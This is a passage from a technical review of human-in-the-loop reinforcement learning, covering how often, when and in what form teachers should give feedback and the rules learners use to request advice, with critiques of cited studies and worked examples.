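| NAO, 2 joints | Feedback helped, with intermediate rates best | High rates did best; learners at 0.7 and above reached every target |
| NAO, 4 joints | High rates helped most | Most of the benefit disappeared; rates of 0.9 and above did harm |
| KUKA, 2 joints | No benefit; very high rates did harm | Feedback reduced failures |
| KUKA, 4 joints | Intermediate rates helped | The highest rates still did harm |
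| KUKA, 7 joints | Low to medium rates helped; very high rates did harm | High rates began to help but were not the best |

The number of joints doesn't predict the best feedback rate. With two joints, feedback helped the NAO early on but had no effect on the KUKA. With four, high rates gave the NAO its best early performance but hindered the KUKA. Harnack and colleagues conclude that high rates are mostly beneficial in the long run, with the four-joint NAO as the exception. Their results for the four-joint KUKA fit that conclusion poorly, since the highest rates did significant harm throughout training. Both that arm and the seven-joint one were still improving when training stopped.

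The researchers compared learners after the same number of steps, by which point a learner with a rate of 0.9 had made about nine times as many requests as one with a rate of 0.1. This comparison favours high rates, yet some of the learners with much more help still did worse.

Harnack and colleagues suspect that training was too easy for these learners. If the teacher catches nearly every bad movement, the learner rarely gets into the awkward positions that follow one, so it never learns to recover from them before the test, where it has to work without the teacher.

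To measure how much easier feedback makes a task, they ran untrained learners at each request rate with learning turned off, then divided the failure rate with feedback by the failure rate without it. The request rates that worked best early in training gave ratios between about 0.78 and 0.95, while much lower ratios tended to go with harm. For example, if an untrained robot misses 80% of its targets alone, a suitable early request rate would reduce that to between 62% and 76%.

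This rule could be useful because the best early rates ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across the five arms. But the researchers derived it from those same arms and didn't test it on a new task. It also requires a trial at each candidate rate before learning starts, which is easy when the teacher is a program but would take up a human teacher's time.

Harnack and colleagues' results partly support both earlier findings. High feedback rates often worked well eventually, as Stahlhut and colleagues would expect, and intermediate rates were often best earlier on, as Millán-Arias and colleagues reported. The results show that both patterns can occur among reaching tasks. But Harnack and colleagues did not repeat the pole-balancing experiment, so they did not establish what caused the earlier disagreement.

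### Changing the rate during training

Harnack and colleagues recommend adjusting the feedback rate during training because the best rate changed as the learners improved. In their main experiment, each learner's rate stayed fixed throughout training. They tested a changing rate only once, on the two-joint KUKA. That learner received no feedback at first, then received it at a rate of 0.5 from the fourteenth pass through the training targets and 0.99 from the eighteenth.

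This learner combined the fast start of the learners without feedback with the later progress of those with a lot of it. Its performance dropped briefly when the feedback rate changed, but over the whole run it did better than the learners with fixed rates. The schedule follows the pattern already seen in the fixed-rate runs on the same arm. The experiment therefore shows that a well-chosen change in rate can help, but not how to choose one for a task that nobody has first studied at several fixed rates.

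It also doesn't show that changing the rate saves feedback. The schedule postponed the requests, which then came after almost every movement. A fair test for someone with a limited budget would give the fixed and changing schedules the same total number of requests.

The number of feedback requests would exhaust a human teacher on the harder arms. On the seven-joint KUKA, learners with low and medium feedback rates first peaked after about two million steps. Even at a rate of 0.1, that is about 200,000 requests, or 167 hours of answering at three seconds each. The two-joint NAO is more realistic, since 10,000 steps at the same rate would take about 50 minutes. The results are useful as evidence of how feedback can help or harm, but not as a source of rates to use with human teachers.

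### Early, regular or late

A person with time to give only a little feedback has to decide when in training to give it. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared three schedules, in which teachers concentrated their feedback near the start, spread it regularly over the whole run, or saved most of it for the end.

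Ten volunteers taught learners to balance a pole on a cart and to play a version of Pac-Man with two pieces of food and one ghost on a five-by-five grid. Each volunteer completed five formal runs of 60 to 90 minutes. The default was feedback on 1% of steps. The screen showed the percentage of steps on which the volunteer had given feedback so far, and volunteers could slow the game down to give themselves time to respond.

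In Pac-Man, Yu and colleagues found early advice far more efficient than regular or late advice, though they give no figure for the difference. A plausible reason is that early advice improves the learner's choices over more games. A learner without guidance may also have settled into bad habits by the time late advice arrives.

However, the set-up also favoured early advice by giving it more weight. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the learner multiplied the teacher's influence by a weight that fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the 30,000 games. Feedback in the first third of training would have had an average weight of about 0.83, compared with 0.17 in the last third. Late advice would have had less effect even if the learner had needed it just as much. A better comparison would give each piece of feedback the same weight whenever it arrived.

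Sophie's teachers gave more feedback as training went on, so people may not give most of their feedback early unless asked. But early advice should not be a universal rule, since feedback did not help the two-joint KUKA learner until late in training. Stahlhut and colleagues also expected feedback to matter more at the start, but left that question for later work.

A planner could schedule a modest amount of feedback early and reserve some of the budget so the teacher can step in again if the learner stops improving or makes a new kind of mistake. Choosing the states in which to ask for feedback is a separate problem, and choosing them well could help the learner improve more with the same budget.

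The quality of feedback can matter more than its timing or amount. Yu and colleagues also used a simulated teacher to vary how often the learner received guidance and how often that guidance was correct. In the pole-balancing task, when the teacher gave guidance on 1% of steps and was right 80% of the time, all four standard methods they tested learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. When it gave guidance on every step but was right only half the time, which is chance level with two actions, all four performed poorly. A teacher who is guessing should therefore give no feedback, even when much more is allowed.

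### Spacing reviews within one piece of work

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider a related case in which an AI system produces one long piece of work and a person can review it only a few times. They argue that the reviews should come close together at first and further apart later, with the gap before each review at least as long as the gap before the previous one.

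Their model divides the work into T stages, such as the paragraphs of a report, and allows K reviews. The aim is to choose review stages s₁ to s_K that minimise:

total loss = error in the finished work + c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(s_K)

Here c(s) is the cost of a review at stage s. The argument rests on three main assumptions:

- The expected error in a new stage grows with the number of stages since the last review, in the same way after every review.
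- A review reduces the error in the stages since the previous one to a fixed fraction, κ.
- Later reviews cost more, because the person has more work to read.

The result follows from swapping the gaps between reviews. Suppose the reviews come at stages 3 and 4, so the first gap is three stages and the second is one. Swapping the gaps moves the reviews to stages 1 and 4. The total error stays the same because the gap lengths haven't changed, but the first review now costs less. The same swap improves any schedule in which a gap is shorter than the one before it.

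An example with ten stages and three reviews shows how much the spacing matters. Error grows by one unit per stage since the last review. Each review removes 80% of the error in the stages it covers (κ = 0.2), and a review at stage s costs 0.4 × s. Luo and Ding's method for finding the best schedule puts the reviews at stages 1, 4 and 9, for an error of 5.4 and a review cost of 5.6, or 11.0 in total. Even spacing at stages 3, 6 and 9 lowers the error to 4.6 but raises the review cost to 7.2, for a total of 11.8.

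Luo and Ding compared five review schedules in two experiments. In one, a language model wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, and in the other it built ten web pages. Other language models acted as the reviewer and the judge, so no people took part. The researchers estimated the effort of reviewing from the draft's length or the stage number, without timing anyone.

| Reviews after stages | Quality of related-work sections (1 to 10) | Quality of web pages (1 to 10) |
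|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

Having any reviews was much better than having none. For the related-work sections, the five schedules produced almost equal quality, and the small differences could be due to chance. The reason to review these sections early is that it saves reading. Reviews at stages 7, 8 and 9 required about 60% more reading than reviews at stages 1, 4 and 9. The quality of the web pages differed more between schedules, but ten pages were too few to tell whether the best schedule was really better than the nearly even one, with reviews at stages 2, 5 and 8.

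These experiments are also a weak test of the principle. Four of the five schedules have gaps that never shrink, so the best one was likely to satisfy the principle even if the principle were false. The only schedule that violates it also had no review until stage 7, and that delay could explain its poor result on the web pages.

Training a reinforcement learner differs from this kind of work in two ways that affect the spacing. A reviewer has to read a growing draft, but a teacher who judges a robot's latest movement doesn't have to rewatch its earlier practice. Under Luo and Ding's own model, the gaps between reviews should differ by no more than one stage if later reviews take no more effort than earlier ones. Also, a review improves one document or web page, whereas feedback in training changes the policy that the learner will use in later attempts. Someone planning to teach mostly at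 the start therefore needs evidence from the learner's own learning curve rather than from the principle. The principle applies more directly when a trained robot carries out one long job, such as assembling a cabinet, and a person has to inspect everything built so far at each check.

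## Choosing the kind of feedback to ask for

In an hour, a teacher might give 1,000 key presses or 20 demonstrations. One demonstration usually tells the learner far more than one key press, but 20 demonstrations may still teach it less than 1,000 key presses. The planner should therefore compare kinds of feedback by how much they improve the learner per minute of the teacher's time:

learning per minute = improvement per answer ÷ minutes per answer

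These are active minutes, so they include time spent watching and deciding. Cui, Koppol and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* that researchers have no standard measure of teaching cost that covers every kind of feedback.

| Kind of feedback | What one answer tells the learner | Time per answer | What the teacher must know | Typical mistakes |
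|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Whether an action was acceptable | A key press | What good behaviour looks like | Pressing late, praising too readily |
| Action advice | The best action in one state | A key press, after working out the action | How to do the task | Pressing late, recommending a poor action |
| Directional correction | Which way to change an action | A key press | Which way the action was wrong | Correcting an action that was already good enough |
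| Comparison | Which of two attempts is better | Watching both attempts | What they want | Guessing when the attempts are nearly equal |
| Demonstration | A whole way of doing the task | At least as long as the task | How to do the task and control the robot | Clumsy control |

### Information and mistakes

One way to compare these answers is to count bits. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold and colleagues note that advice naming one of n actions carries log₂ n bits, so naming one of eight actions carries 3 bits. A judgement carries at most 1 bit. If the learner picks one of eight actions at random and only one is right, the teacher will disapprove seven times out of eight on average, and the judgement carries only about 0.54 bits.

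Mistakes reduce these figures sharply. If a teacher's yes-or-no answers are right with probability p, each carries:

information = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At 80% accuracy, a judgement of whether an action was right or wrong carries only 0.28 bits. Advice about which of eight actions to take loses a smaller share of its information, and carries 1.72 bits if the mistakes are spread evenly over the seven wrong actions. Suppose that a judgement takes 3 seconds, a piece of advice takes 10, and the learner's actions are right half the time.

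| Accuracy | Judgements, bits per minute | Advice, bits per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 10.3 |

Judgements are slightly better than advice when the teacher never makes a mistake, but much worse when one answer in five is wrong, so the planner needs to know the accuracy of each kind of feedback as well as its speed. Bits measure only how much the learner could learn from an answer, so an algorithm that makes poor use of advice may still improve more from judgements.

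### Judgements against action advice

Bignold and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two kinds of feedback from the twenty people who taught the Mountain Car learner. All were university students with no experience of machine learning. Ten of them agreed or disagreed with the car's last action, adding 1 to the car's reward or subtracting 1. The other ten told the car to accelerate left or right, and it always did. Each person taught for a single episode.

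The students who gave advice responded on more than twice as many steps as those who gave judgements, took nearly twice the share of their opportunities to respond, and were nearly twice as accurate. Bignold and colleagues treated any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant, and that cutoff is the p-value of one of their own results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and number of answers are significant, but the difference in response rate (p = 0.11) is not.

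The researchers conclude from the number of steps with an answer that people who give advice are willing to help for longer. Most people in both groups said afterwards that they were happy with the time they spent. The advice group was more confident in its accuracy.

Bignold and colleagues think slow responses caused much of the gap in accuracy. When a teacher answered late, the answer applied to the next step instead of the intended one. Late advice was often still right, because the best action in Mountain Car is usually the same from one step to the next, but a late judgement was more likely to be wrong, because an untrained car keeps changing its action. A learner that matched each judgement to earlier actions, as TAMER does, might have received more accurate judgements from the same people.

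The experiment also removed the main disadvantage of advice, which is that the teacher has to know what to do. A five-minute introduction explained the best way to drive the car, and participants had only two actions to recommend. People teaching an unfamiliar task with many possible actions might give worse advice and take longer to give it. The study didn't compare how well the cars learned. However, Bignold and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Griffith and colleagues in which a simulated teacher's advice helped more than its judgements in most cases.

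### When simple answers cost more

A single yes-or-no answer takes little effort to give. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) provides figures that help test whether asking for such answers also keeps the teacher's total effort low. The teacher in that study gives directional corrections ("more to the left"), as in D-COACH.

The system first collects these corrections for a set of actions, and a neural network learns from them to predict how the teacher would change any action in any state. The learner can then improve an action without asking the teacher again:

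improved action = action + predicted change

It repeats this step until the predicted change is very small or it reaches a set number of repeats. During training, the learner improves its actions this way in every second episode, up to a fixed cut-off, and explores by itself in the others.

Schiavi and colleagues tested the method on a simplified billiards game and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. A simulated teacher provided the feedback in both tasks. With 500 to 1,000 directional corrections, the billiards task needed about a third less training.

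| Kind of feedback | Answers needed for billiards | Answers needed for navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Directional corrections | 500 to 1,000 | 350 to 500 |
| Yes-or-no judgements | About five times as many | Almost ten times as many |
| Demonstrations | About the same number | 50 to 100 |

The researchers then taught the navigation task themselves and gave 500 directional corrections in less than 40 minutes, or at most 4.8 seconds each. If each judgement took as long, matching those corrections would take well over three hours in billiards and more than six in navigation. Judgements would be as quick overall only if each took less than about 1 second in billiards and half a second in navigation. A person could press a key that fast, but probably couldn't also watch the action and decide whether it was good. In billiards, the simulated teacher approved only shots within 5 degrees of the correct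 direction, which would be difficult to judge by eye.

Demonstrations could take less of the teacher's time than directional corrections in the navigation task, because the learner needs so few of them. At 4.8 seconds per correction, demonstrations would save time if each took less than about 24 to 34 seconds. However, a simple rule of heading towards the goal guided the robot about as well as demonstrations and needed no teacher. A planner should try an obvious rule like this before asking anyone for help.

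These estimates combine answer counts from a simulated teacher with the speed of researchers who knew the system well. Schiavi and colleagues did not time judgements or demonstrations, and a newcomer might be slower at giving those as well as corrections. The policy trained on their corrections steered a real robot through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

Directional corrections work best when the learner is already nearly right. In a further simulation, the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, which lowered its success rate from 93% to 72%. After 500 corrections, the rate rose to 82%. In a building with narrow corridors and doorways, the robot's success rate was 68%, and corrections lowered it to 65% or 61%, depending on how much they could change each action. A probabilistic route planner that could change actions by the same amount raised the rate to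 93%, so the robot could have done much better, but only with larger changes than it learned to make.

### Questions that are easy to answer

How much effort an answer takes and how much information it gives also depend on the particular question. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studied robots that learn what a user wants by asking the user to compare options. In its example, a robot is trying to learn how fast to pick up plates. Knowing only that the best speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, it might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. An accurate answer would rule out half the range, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart.

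Many robots chose their questions by volume removal, a method that looks for the answer expected to rule out the most possibilities. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical options receive the highest possible score under this method, even though the answer would teach the robot nothing. Their alternative subtracts the teacher's uncertainty from the robot's:

expected information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − teacher's average uncertainty about the answer

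The average covers all the preferences that the teacher might have under the robot's model. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to both answers, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the teacher would also answer at random, the question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the teacher would be certain of the answer whatever their preferences, it is worth 1 bit. If the teacher would choose the better option 80% of the time, it is worth 0.28 bits, the same as a judgement with that accuracy.

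The method therefore favours easy questions without needing a separate score for easiness. It does need a model of how people choose. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the more one option suits a person, the more likely they are to pick it:

probability of choosing A = e^(value of A) ÷ (e^(value of A) + e^(value of B))

The researchers tested the method with 15 people in two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people who taught a real robot to reach past obstacles. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People rated the new questions as easier in all three tasks. In the simulations, they also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart and preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the new questions. The researchers didn't time the answers, so the study doesn't show how much time the new questions saved.

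The robot can also set a minimum amount of information for each question and stop once no question is expected to meet its minimum. This rule works because, in the model, earlier answers never make later ones more informative on average. To set the minimums, the planner has to decide how many bits justify a minute of the teacher's time. If a minute requires 0.3 bits, a comparison that takes 20 seconds requires 0.1 bits.

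An easy question can still confuse people. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) warns that questions chosen for how much the robot can learn from the answers may seem arbitrary or misleading to the person answering, who can't see what the robot already knows.

Ratings can be more reliable than comparisons. Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier study in which people judging machine translations agreed with one another more when they rated each translation on a five-point scale than when they chose between two. They had the most trouble choosing between translations of similar quality. The researchers could adjust the ratings for people who were generally strict or generous, and they left out people who contradicted themselves. A model trained on ratings of only 800 translations improved the translation program by more than 1 point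 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

### Changing the kind of question during training

A learner that knows almost nothing may need a demonstration, while a more advanced one may only need to settle a detail. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that asking for demonstrations before comparisons gives the robot at least as much information as the reverse order. The robot can then choose comparisons that settle what the demonstrations left unclear. The proof assumes a particular model of how people demonstrate and doesn't account for the teacher's time.

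*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the robot choose the kind of question each time. Before each request, the algorithm estimates how much information it would gain from the best available demonstration, correction, comparison or yes-or-no judgement. It then requests the most informative one and updates its estimate of what the teacher wants.

In three of the four simulated tasks, the robot asked for one demonstration and then almost entirely for comparisons. In the fourth, which had no demonstrations, its first 14 to 18 requests were for corrections and the rest were for comparisons. Averaged over all tasks, it learned better than robots limited to one kind of feedback and better than a robot that always began with three demonstrations. The advantage was clearest when the robot always started from the same position, so that a second demonstration would add little new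 information.

The algorithm can also account for effort. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a judgement, and the robot then asked for more judgements. They chose these costs as an example and didn't measure them with people. The formula also weakens the effect of cost, because it divides the information by the logarithm of the cost:

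score = expected information ÷ log(cost)

A demonstration takes four times as long as a judgement, but the formula's penalty for it is only 1.9 times as large. If a demonstration would provide 2 bits and a judgement 0.8, the demonstration scores higher under the formula, although the judgement provides 60% more information per minute. The choice can also depend on whether the planner measures time in seconds or minutes, because changing the unit changes the ratio between the logarithms. A planner who wants the most information per minute should divide the information by the time itself rather than by a logarithm.

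### Choosing feedback by its cost

Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, do divide by the cost itself. They adapted a German-to-English translation program to the style of recorded talks. A second neural network, the regulator, reads each German sentence and the program's draft translation, then chooses among four options:

- The teacher corrects the whole translation, at a cost of one unit per character changed.
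- The teacher marks the correct parts, at a cost of one unit per word marked.
- The program learns from its own draft, at no cost to the teacher.
- The program skips the sentence, also at no cost.

After each batch of 32 sentences, the researchers measure how much the program has improved on a separate set of translations. They then reward the regulator's choices according to this rule:

reward = improvement ÷ (cost + 1)

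Adding 1 to the cost prevents division by zero when the teacher does nothing. It also strongly favours zero-cost options. In one of their examples, a full correction cost 59 units, so it would have to improve the program 60 times as much as a zero-cost option to get the same reward.

Existing human translations were used to simulate the feedback and determine its cost. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over three training runs. Before this training, the program scored 24.84.

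| Feedback used | Characters changed and words marked | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
| Full corrections only | 417,000 | 25.60 |
| Markings only | 32,000 | 25.10 |
| Own drafts only | 0 | 25.33 |
| Regulator: corrections and markings | 88,000 | 25.27 |
| Regulator: corrections, markings and own drafts | 18,000 | 25.23 |
| Regulator: all four options | 68,000 | 25.23 |

The lowest-effort regulator achieved about half the improvement of full corrections with about 4% of the effort. But the program improved at least as much by learning only from its own drafts, which required no human effort, so this test gives no reason to ask a person for less than full corrections. A regulator that mixed corrections and markings did better on literary books, scoring 15.00 compared with 14.87 for full corrections and 14.73 for own drafts, though the regulator's score comes from a single run.

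The costs also leave out reading. Markings require as much reading as corrections do, so they probably save less time than the table suggests. Kreutzer and Riezler acknowledge they may have overestimated the cost of corrections relative to the program's own drafts.

Their rule rewards immediate improvement and gives up some long-term quality, so it suits a teacher with little time and many sentences better than a planner who needs the best possible program. Full corrections overtook the regulators at a total cost of 80,000 to 120,000 units, depending on the regulator's options.

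The regulator behaved much like a simple rule that uses the kind of feedback with the best average reward three-quarters of the time and tries the others in the remaining quarter. It didn't seem to save corrections for difficult sentences. A planner could follow that rule without a second neural network, weighing improvement against the measured minutes each kind of feedback takes. The improvement would be harder to measure. Kreutzer and Riezler could check each batch automatically against more than 2,000 translated sentences, but a planner with a physical robot would again need many test runs.

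## Deciding when the learner should ask for advice

A learner that may make 50 requests in 100,000 steps of practice can ask once every 2,000 steps on average. To use those requests well, it needs a rule it can apply at each step before it acts. Most rules that researchers have tried rely on one of four signals: the learner can't tell which action is best, it has not been in a similar state before, a wrong action would have serious consequences, or it has stopped improving.

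### How the rules work

Under Clouse's uncertainty rule, the learner asks when its highest and lowest Q-values in a state are close:

ask if max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) < threshold

Torrey and Taylor use the same subtraction to measure how much the choice of action matters. They call the result the importance of the state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

I(s) is close to 0 when every action leads to about the same reward, so that it hardly matters what the learner does, and large when one action wins a game and another loses it. A learner with an importance rule asks for advice when I(s) is above its threshold, while a learner with Clouse's rule asks when the same number is below its threshold. Torrey and Taylor avoid this conflict by calculating importance from the Q-values of a fully trained teacher. A trained teacher's I(s) shows how much the choice of action matters, but a beginner's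 may be small only because the beginner has learned nothing about the state yet.

A novelty rule treats each state as a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. The learner finds the most similar state in its records and measures how far away it is:

ask if distance to the nearest earlier state > threshold

With few enough states, the learner can simply count its visits to each one and ask in those it has rarely visited.

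A stall rule is based on the learner's recent results, not its current state. The learner asks for advice when its performance has fallen by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps.

*Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other rules, based on the learner's prediction error (the bracketed term in the Q-learning update) and on a probability of asking that shrinks over time.

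### One state under six rules

Suppose the cup-sorting robot is holding a red cup over a shelf of glasses, and the left-hand bin is one turn away. Dropping the cup here breaks a glass, which earns a reward of −1 and ends the attempt. The robot has hardly practised in this state, but a teacher program has had plenty of practice in it.

| Action | Learner's Q-value | Teacher's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
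| Turn left | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Grasp again | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Turn right | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Release | 0.11 | −1.00 |

The learner's gap is 0.04 and the teacher's is 1.75. With some plausible thresholds, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Learner's gap of 0.04 is below 0.1 | Ask |
| Importance, learner's Q-values | Learner's gap of 0.04 is not above 0.5 | Don't ask |
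| Importance, teacher's Q-values | Teacher's gap of 1.75 is above 0.5 | Give advice |
| Correction of important mistakes | Important state, but the learner already plans to turn left | Give no advice |
| Novelty | Nearest earlier state is 0.2 away, within a limit of 0.3 | Don't ask |
| Stall | No improvement for 500 steps, with a limit of 400 | Ask |

The learner is about to choose the right action based on poor estimates. Advice would not change this step, but it might help the next time, when slightly different estimates could make the robot let go of the cup.

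After the robot has broken several glasses, its Q-values might be 0.52 for turning left, 0.50 for grasping again, 0.40 for turning right and −0.90 for releasing. The gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is now 1.42, so the learner asks under the importance rule, although it has already learned to avoid the disaster that makes the state important. Under Clouse's uncertainty rule it no longer asks, even though it can barely tell which of its two best actions is better. A designer could detect this uncertainty by subtracting the second-highest Q-value from the highest, but the learner would then also ask in many states where two actions are equally good.

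### When the teacher chooses

Torrey and Taylor compared four ways for a teacher program to distribute a fixed number of pieces of advice while it observes every state the learner reaches.

- In early advising, the teacher gives advice in the first n states.
- In importance advising, it gives advice only where I(s) reaches a threshold.
- In mistake correcting, the learner announces its next action, and the teacher replies only if the state is important enough and the action differs from its own choice.
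- In predictive advising, the learner announces nothing, so the teacher predicts the action from the learner's past behaviour and replies if it expects a mistake.

In Pac-Man, the best way to use the advice depended on the learner. One kind of learner described the game with 16 simple features and could reach about 2,600 points. Early advice helped it a lot, and the best teachers gave most of their advice within ten games. Another kind used seven carefully designed features and could reach about 3,800 points. With a teacher of the same kind, early advice did not measurably speed up its learning. Mistake correcting helped it most, and the best version spread the advice over 100 games. The case for early advice is therefore weaker when the learner has more to learn and the teacher can identify its mistakes.

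Predictive advising worked when the teacher predicted the learner's moves accurately. At about 80% accuracy, it did nearly as well as mistake correcting in some pairings, but at 61% it did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, where a single move rarely decides an episode and teachers predicted only 44% to 59% of actions, mistake correcting and importance advising tended to have small advantages.

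The small advantage of importance advising over early advising may be overstated, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, whereas early advising had no threshold to tune. Someone training a single robot would have to choose a threshold without seeing ten complete training runs. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) instead trains a program to decide when to give advice, using inputs that include the learner's state and the remaining budget. This removes the hand-set threshold, but the program needs experience of teaching before it can choose well.

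Human teachers don't have Q-values, so they would have to judge the importance of each state themselves. They would also have to watch every state until the budget ran out, and mistake correcting would require the learner to pause before every action.

### Asking when a state is unfamiliar or ambiguous

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) let the learner decide when to ask for advice. Their learner receives no reward from the environment and only imitates the teacher. Each demonstration is a single action in a single state, which makes it close to what this report calls action advice.

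The learner trains a classifier, a program that predicts which action the teacher would choose in a given state and how confident it is in the prediction. Before each action, the learner makes two checks:

1. It measures the distance from the current state to the nearest state that the teacher has demonstrated. The limit is three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour.
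2. It compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold.

If the state passes both checks, the learner acts by itself. Otherwise it stops and requests a demonstration, adds it to its records, retrains the classifier and recalculates the thresholds. At the start it has no records, so it asks at every step. Training ends when the learner can repeat the task without asking.

The distance and confidence checks detect different problems. If the demonstrated states form a ring around an empty area, many classifiers would be most confident in the middle of the ring, although the teacher has never shown the learner what to do there. Measuring the distance to the demonstrated states reveals this problem. Low confidence often occurs where the teacher chose different actions in states that look alike to the learner. More demonstrations may resolve this, but not if the teacher is inconsistent or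 can see something that the learner's sensors miss. A learner with a fixed confidence threshold could then go on asking indefinitely, which is one reason Chernova and Veloso adjust the thresholds to the data.

If the teacher is slow to respond, the learner keeps checking the state while it waits and resumes work if the state changes to a familiar one. This only works in tasks where stopping is safe.

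In a simulated driving task, the learner needed fewer demonstrations when it, rather than a human teacher, chose the states. Chernova and Veloso attribute this to differences in how the teacher and the learner perceive the task, which make it hard for the teacher to tell which states the learner confuses. However, the complete method performed best when the teacher also corrected mistakes, which requires watching the learner, so needing fewer demonstrations doesn't show that the teacher could stop watching.

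A novelty rule also requires a teacher who knows about unusual states, because those are the states the learner will ask about. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, simulated a robot that could clean a table by either of two routes. A teacher program that had mastered the shorter route earned more reward than one that had practised both, but its learners learned more slowly and earned less. The specialist teacher had little experience of states off its usual route and gave poor advice there. Anyone who expects questions about rare situations should check that the teacher can answer them.

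Cruz and colleagues timed their advice at random. Raising its frequency from 25% to 100% of steps made little difference, but its accuracy mattered a lot. At the 25% rate, advice that was right 75% of the time was not clearly better than no advice, but advice that was right 95% of the time worked almost as well as perfect advice. The robot's task had only 53 states, and some wrong actions ended the attempt at once, so bad advice was unusually harmful.

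### Sharing the choice in Pac-Man

Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, measured how much the teacher has to watch the learner under each kind of rule. They used the seven-feature version of Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man learner, which practised alone for 100 games before teaching began. The teacher was a trained program with a limited advice budget.

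In the teacher-chosen version, the teacher checked every state and corrected the learner when I(s) was above 200 and the learner had picked a different action. In the learner-chosen versions, the teacher looked only when the learner asked, and the learner used one of three rules:

- It asked when its own Q-value gap was above 50 (importance).
- It asked when the gap was below 30 (uncertainty).
- It asked when the distance to the nearest earlier state was above average (novelty).

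Teacher-chosen correction produced the best learning. After 200 games with the teacher, learners under this rule averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule. The other rules all beat no advice, but the differences among them were not statistically significant.

Amir and colleagues then combined the approaches. The learner asked for attention when its own gap was above 50, and the teacher applied its stricter test before correcting. After giving advice, the teacher kept watching until the learner no longer needed help, which avoids some switching back and forth. Learners taught this way did as well as those with teacher-chosen correction. They averaged 18.5 points more, but this difference is too small to matter in practice.

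| Who chooses | States watched | Length of teaching period |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher corrects important mistakes | 72,382 | 90 games in one passage, 50 in another |
| Learner asks in important states, teacher corrects | 64,711 | 140 games |
| Learner asks in unfamiliar states | 6,359 | Under 40 games |

When the learner and teacher shared the choice of when to give advice, the teacher watched about 11% less, but the teaching period was longer. The increase was probably 50 games, from 90 with teacher-chosen correction to 140 with the joint method. The paper gives the length of teacher-chosen correction as both 90 games and 50, but 90 fits its later statement that the joint method took 50 games longer. The 50 may be that difference copied into the wrong place.

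If 90 is right, the teacher watched about 804 states per game when it did all the choosing and 462 when it shared the choice. With shared choice, it watched 43% less per game, but for 56% more games. Because the teaching takes longer, the joint method would suit someone who is present anyway, such as a driver in a car that is learning to drive, better than an expert who has to travel to a laboratory. Before the budget ran out, the learner asked for attention in about half of all states, so a person could hardly do anything else in between. Interrupting someone who has other work is a separate problem for the planner.

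A person who watches each state for one second would need about 20 hours for 72,382 states, about 18 for 64,711, and less than 2 for 6,359. Someone with only an afternoon would have to use the novelty rule or another rule that lets the learner choose when to ask, and accept slower learning.

The learner's estimates of importance were inaccurate but still useful. When Amir and colleagues had the learner request attention at random in half of all states instead, it did worse and the teacher had to watch more. The importance rule caused many unnecessary requests, which the teacher could decline, but it missed few important states. The uncertainty and novelty rules did worse than random requests when the researchers combined them with the teacher's test, because they rarely drew attention to important states. In Pac-Man, a small gap between the estimated values of moves often meant that no move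 would do much harm.

More practice before teaching made the learner's importance estimates more accurate. After 300 games alone, the joint method required the teacher to watch about 92,000 fewer states than teacher-chosen correction did, and took only 10 games longer. After 100 games alone, the saving was about 7,700 states. The learner also had less to gain from advice after the longer practice. These results favour letting a learner practise alone at first if it can do so cheaply and safely.

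The novelty rule did relatively better in a version where the learner had first practised without power pellets, the items that let Pac-Man eat ghosts. Without advice, the learner never discovered how to use them. States near a power pellet were both unfamiliar and important, so by asking in unfamiliar states, the learner drew the teacher's attention to important ones more often. The joint importance method still performed best.

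Amir and colleagues expect importance to work poorly where the learner can undo most mistakes, for example when a robot maps new territory and can retrace its steps. They suggest uncertainty or novelty for such tasks, but did not test this.

### Asking when progress stalls

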